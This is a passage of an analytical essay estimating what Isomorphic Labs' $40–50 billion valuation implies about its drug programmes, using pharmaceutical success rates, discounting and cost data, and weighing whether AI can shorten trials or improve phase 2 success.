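*Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2022, revised August 2026) estimates the profits from a drug using share prices. When a small company applies to the FDA, its drug has about a 90 percent chance of approval, so its share price should already include about 90 percent of the drug's value. The jump on the day of approval is the remaining 10 percent. The paper estimates from these jumps that an approved drug from a small company is worth $2.16 billion on average, counting all its future profits.

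Sales forecasts give a similar figure. According to Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, the late-stage drugs of 20 large companies have average forecast peak sales of $598 million a year. Assuming ten years of sales at that level and a 60 percent profit margin, such a drug would be worth $2.2 billion at approval. Without the new obesity and diabetes drugs, the average falls to $353 million, and the same calculation gives $1.3 billion.

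A new programme has an 8.5 percent chance of being worth $2.16 billion at approval, which gives it an expected value of $183 million at that point. Because approval is 14.8 years away, that is equivalent to $45 million today. Subtracting the $28 million of costs leaves about $17 million.

A programme's value rises as it advances, because some of the risk, cost and waiting is over. With the same figures, a programme is worth $46 million when preclinical work begins and $107 million when it enters phase 1. Aryal and colleagues independently estimated a similar preclinical value, $50 million, from the rise in small companies' share prices when they announce a new drug candidate.

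### How many programmes the price implies

If each new programme is worth $17 million, Isomorphic would need about 2,350 of them to be worth $40 billion and 2,940 to be worth $50 billion. It says it has more than 20. Even if 20 programmes were about to enter phase 1 and Isomorphic owned them outright, they would be worth $2.1 billion, or 4 to 5 percent of the price. Some of them belong to partners, who will keep most of the profits. Part of the valuation is also cash. If the valuation is post-money, the new $5 billion is an eighth of $40 billion or a tenth of $50 billion, and the number of programmes needed falls in proportion.

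Choosing more lucrative diseases would not add much to Isomorphic's value. Aryal and colleagues value an approved cancer drug from a small company at $6.6 billion, three times the average. But they value a new cancer candidate at only $47 million, because its expected development costs are much higher. For immune disease, Isomorphic's other area, they value an approved drug at $2.1 billion and a new candidate at $64 million.

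Investors are presumably betting that Isomorphic's programmes will be better than average. The next table shows the effect of two large improvements. In one, discovery takes six months and costs $1.5 million. In the other, the phase 2 success rate doubles to 71.8 percent, which doubles the overall chance of approval to 17 percent.

| Assumption | Value of a new programme | Programmes for $40 billion | Programmes for $50 billion |
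|---|---|---|---|
| Average programme | $17 million | 2,350 | 2,940 |
| Discovery in six months | $43 million | 930 | 1,170 |
| Phase 2 success doubled | $58 million | 690 | 860 |
| Both | $105 million | 380 | 470 |

Doubling the success rate adds $41 million to the value of a new programme, and faster discovery adds $26 million. Of that $26 million, $10 million comes from assuming that a shorter discovery stage also costs less, and about $15 million comes from the time saved. Faster discovery adds nothing to a programme that already has its molecule, while doubling the success rate raises that programme's value at the start of preclinical work from $46 million to $112 million.

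Together, the two improvements add $88 million, more than the sum of their separate effects, because an earlier approval is worth more when it is more likely. But even with both, Isomorphic would need about 20 times as many programmes as it has to be worth $40 billion.

David Shaywitz, a physician who writes about the drug industry, reports a similar finding in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). He and his co-authors on the Nature Reviews Drug Discovery paper modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development, and found that better clinical success, especially around phase 2, had the greatest effect. Most work on AI in drug research has gone into finding molecules, which Shaywitz compares to looking for lost keys under the streetlight, because that is where data are plentiful.

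### Years to months

In January 2025, Hassabis forecast that drug discovery could shrink to "weeks or months". That is plausible for finding a molecule, at least for targets like Target D. If he meant getting a new medicine to patients, the stages of development take too long for that to happen in the foreseeable future.

Cutting discovery from five years to six months would reduce the total from 14.8 years to 10.3. Even if discovery and preclinical work took no time, the trials and the FDA's review would still take 7.2 years. That estimate may be too low. Sertkaya and colleagues' averages add up to 70 months from phase 1 to a regulatory filing, but BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Returns Grow Again, But Deloitte Warns Progress is ‘Fragile’* reports that drugs now take 100 months, up from about 93 in 2020. With the longer figure, the trials and review would take 9.7 years.

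Whether AI could also shorten the trials depends partly on how the time is spent. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an essay by Daphne Koller, breaks down the 108 months between choosing a candidate and launching the drug. Treating and monitoring patients takes 54 months, regulatory review 16 and preclinical work 12. The other 26 go on tasks such as opening trial sites, finding patients and cleaning up data.

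Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, assumes that AI could remove 40 to 60 percent of those 26 months and 10 to 25 percent of the preclinical work, but none of the time spent observing patients. That would save 12 to 19 months, or 11 to 17 percent of the total. Taking 19 months off the 10.3 years would leave 8.7 years.

These percentages are her own estimates, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Testing whether a drug slows a disease over a year takes a year. Fiona Marshall of Novartis similarly suggests that AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline, but that no algorithm can bypass human safety trials (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*).

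A year saved in trials is also worth more to a drug company than a year saved in discovery. According to WIPO, many large companies apply for a patent shortly before they select a candidate, about eight to ten years before launch. Faster discovery therefore only brings the drug's profits forward, while faster trials also give it more time on the market before competitors can copy it.

### Hundreds of drugs a year

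In January 2026, Lichtenberg reported that Hassabis wanted a process that would generate "dozens of drugs each year". In November, Hassabis told Bloomberg that the platform was meant for hundreds. He did not say whether he was counting designs, drugs in trials or approved medicines, though these counts would differ greatly.

The goal is least plausible if it means approved medicines. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year across all companies. At average success rates, 100 approvals a year would require about 1,180 new programmes a year. Dividing Sertkaya and colleagues' phase 3 cost by their cost per patient gives about 1,700 patients for each drug that reaches that phase, so the company would need to enrol about 290,000 people a year in phase 3 trials alone, which better software cannot achieve by itself.

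He more likely meant new designs that are good enough to develop. A company that could keep producing those would be worth far more than its current programmes. If it starts *N* programmes a year indefinitely, beginning a year from now, and each is worth *v* when it starts, together they are worth *N* × *v*/*r* today, where *r* is the discount rate. At $17 million per programme and a 10 percent discount rate, Isomorphic would have to start 235 programmes a year to be worth $40 billion, or 294 to be worth $50 billion. If it achieved both improvements in the table, it would need 38 or 47 a year, respectively.

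"Hundreds of drugs a year" would therefore justify the price even if the drugs were no better than average, and "dozens" would be enough if discovery were much faster and phase 2 success doubled. This is probably the calculation most favourable to the investors that still assumes ordinary costs and profits.

It has two weaknesses, and the first is its cost. The average programme costs $54 million over its life, allowing for those that stop early, so starting 294 a year would eventually cost about $16 billion a year. The discovery work alone would use up $5 billion before the end of the third year. Isomorphic could license its designs to other companies instead, but it would give up most of the profits.

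The other weakness is a shortage of good targets. Deep Phenotype cites an analysis by L.E.K. Consulting, which found that only 30 new biological targets entered the industry's pipeline in 2024, compared with around 100 a year before the pandemic. About a quarter of the pipeline's drug–target pairs involve just 37 targets. A company that started 294 programmes a year would have to pursue far more untested targets than the whole industry does now, and see more of its drugs fail, or choose targets that already have dozens of competitors, and earn less from each drug. Either way, the last programmes it started each year would probably be worth much less than the first.

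### What sets the pace of drug development

The calculation depends heavily on whether AI can raise success in patients, and people in the field disagree about that.

Sceptics say that a lack of molecules was never the industry's main problem. Santoro (2026) accepts that AI has transformed the search for molecules, but argues that it was not the costly or failure-prone part of making a medicine. Koller makes the same point with data on failures. Deep Phenotype cites a study of 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008, 54 percent of which failed. Of the failures, 57 percent were for lack of efficacy, 17 percent for safety, and most of the rest for commercial reasons.

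On this view, poorly understood biology sets the limit, and AlphaFold's success is a misleading precedent. Proteins fold in much the same way in every species, so the AlphaFold team could pool data from all of them, but researchers can't do the same for human disease. Switching off each of about 19,400 human genes in a few hundred types of cell would take roughly ten million experiments. Researchers have tried about 10,000 such changes, in fewer than 100 types of cell, nearly all of them laboratory cell lines. Koller puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold, before counting combinations of genes, doses or stages of disease.

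Her estimates call for some caution because her company, insitro, has a commercial interest in the problem. insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* describes disease understanding as the fundamental bottleneck, and the company builds large datasets of human biology to address it. But people with different interests have reached similar conclusions. Dogum, who edits a trade publication, is hopeful about AI in drug discovery but highly doubtful that it will cure most diseases within ten years, because too much of biology is still unknown. Shaywitz notes that genomics, recombinant proteins and high-throughput laboratory methods were all important advances, yet the industry's overall productivity did not clearly improve after any of them.

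Optimists reasonably reply that IsoDDE could prevent some of today's efficacy failures if it can design molecules that reach the right tissue and leave others alone. Some drugs with good targets fail only because too little of the drug reaches the diseased tissue, though nobody knows how many, because companies rarely measure drug levels there. Chemists have largely solved a similar problem before. In 1991, poor absorption and related faults caused about 40 percent of drug failures. By 2000, after companies began testing for these faults early, the figure was about 10 percent. Isomorphic has not published evidence that IsoDDE can design molecules that reach only the right tissue.

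There is also evidence from outside AI that a company can double its success rate. AstraZeneca reviewed its failures and became much stricter about which targets it chose, how much of the drug reached them, and which patients it selected. The share of its candidates that completed phase 3 successfully rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016. Drugs whose targets are supported by human genetics are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as drugs without that support. Doubling the success rate is therefore a reasonable goal for Isomorphic, which can use genetic evidence as well as anyone. But competitors can also use that evidence to improve their drugs, and they don't need IsoDDE to do it.

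Hassabis hopes that AI will eventually help with the biology as well. Lichtenberg describes Hassabis's plan for a "virtual cell", a computer model that would predict a treatment's effects before any patient received it. Jayanth, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, also expects better target identification to improve results in phases 2 and 3. If such models worked, they would address the sceptics' main objection. For now, the data shortage that Koller describes is still an obstacle, and the Biohub project is at an early stage.

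AI may help with trial design sooner. According to Dogum, Pathos AI raised $237 million in October 2026 for software that helps select patients and guide the development of cancer drugs. Choosing patients whose disease depends on the drug's target makes a benefit easier to detect, so a trial can be smaller and more likely to succeed. Koller agrees that better patient selection, or an early biological sign that a drug is working, could shorten the time patients must be observed. Her estimate of 11 to 17 percent does not include this.

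Vince Hankes of Thrive Capital told Fortune that all drugs should be designed with software and simulation, as aeroplanes are. If he is right, Isomorphic's reusable software platform is worth more than its current programmes.

The stock market may already value large drug companies partly in this way. Aryal and colleagues estimate that when a large company announces a new preclinical candidate, its market value rises by an average of $824 million, 16 times the rise for a small company. They think some of the rise may reflect what the news suggests about the company's wider research. At $824 million each, 49 to 61 candidates would justify Isomorphic's price. But the estimate comes from only 16 companies, which may also develop more valuable drugs. Those companies can run their own trials and sell the resulting drugs worldwide, neither of which Isomorphic can do yet.

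Deloitte puts the expected return on large drug companies' late-stage drugs at 7.0 percent a year, or 2.9 percent without the obesity and diabetes drugs. Both figures are below the 10 percent discount rate in the example, so doing what an average large drug company does on a bigger scale would not create much value. Isomorphic's platform therefore has to be better than the large companies' methods as well as reusable.

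### A calculation without trial data

Every success rate in the example comes from other companies' drugs, and Isomorphic has no trial results to replace them with. Modest changes to the inputs can reduce the value of a new programme to zero.

| Change to one assumption | Value of a new programme |
|---|---|
| None | $17 million |
| Discount rate of 8 percent | $28 million |
| Discount rate of 11 percent | $13 million |
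| 100 months from phase 1 to filing | $9 million |
| Approved drug worth $3.5 billion | $44 million |
| Approved drug worth $0.85 billion | –$10 million |
| The FDA's success rates for phases 1 to 3 | –$6 million |

The discount rates are realistic alternatives. WIPO gives 7 to 9 percent for large drug companies and says small ones may face much higher rates, while Sertkaya and colleagues use 11 percent after inflation. The two values for an approved drug are the ends of Aryal and colleagues' 95 percent confidence interval.

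Costs are uncertain too. If they were 60 percent higher than in the example, a new programme would be worth nothing. Sertkaya and colleagues put the cost of each approved drug at $879 million, including failures and the cost of capital. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* gives a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion for drugs approved in 2019. Deloitte's figure for large companies is about twice that mean.

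The figure of 2,350 programmes is therefore only a rough guide, but the comparison between the two improvements is more reliable. With the FDA's lower success rates, for example, doubling phase 2 success still adds more to a new programme than cutting discovery to six months, although the gap is smaller.

Averages also don't show how widely drug sales vary. Deloitte expects about 9 percent of the projects in the late-stage pipeline to bring in around 70 percent of the risk-adjusted peak sales, and more than half never to sell $250 million a year. One exceptional drug could be worth more to Isomorphic than hundreds of average programmes. Under the same assumptions about margins and years of sales, a drug that sold $10 billion a year would be worth $37 billion at approval. But at the start of discovery, with an 8.5 percent chance of success and 14.8 years to wait for approval, that programme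 would be worth only about $740 million.

WIPO points out that the method also assumes a fixed plan. It allows for stopping after a failure, but not for changing the plan after good news. Isomorphic might change direction if it found that one of its cancer drugs works in several other diseases, or that IsoDDE is much better at antibodies than at pills. Real options analysis, which adapts the mathematics of financial options, estimates the value of this flexibility. Flexibility is probably worth more to Isomorphic than to most companies, because it has $5 billion in new money and few commitments. But an analyst would also have to guess how widely the possible outcomes vary, because the software has no record in patients.

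An investor who expects 47 excellent programmes a year can use the same formula to reach $50 billion, so the calculation cannot show that this price is wrong. The best test of that expectation will be the phase 2 results of Isomorphic's own drugs. If its first trial starts at the beginning of 2027 and proceeds at average speed, phase 2 will finish around late 2030.
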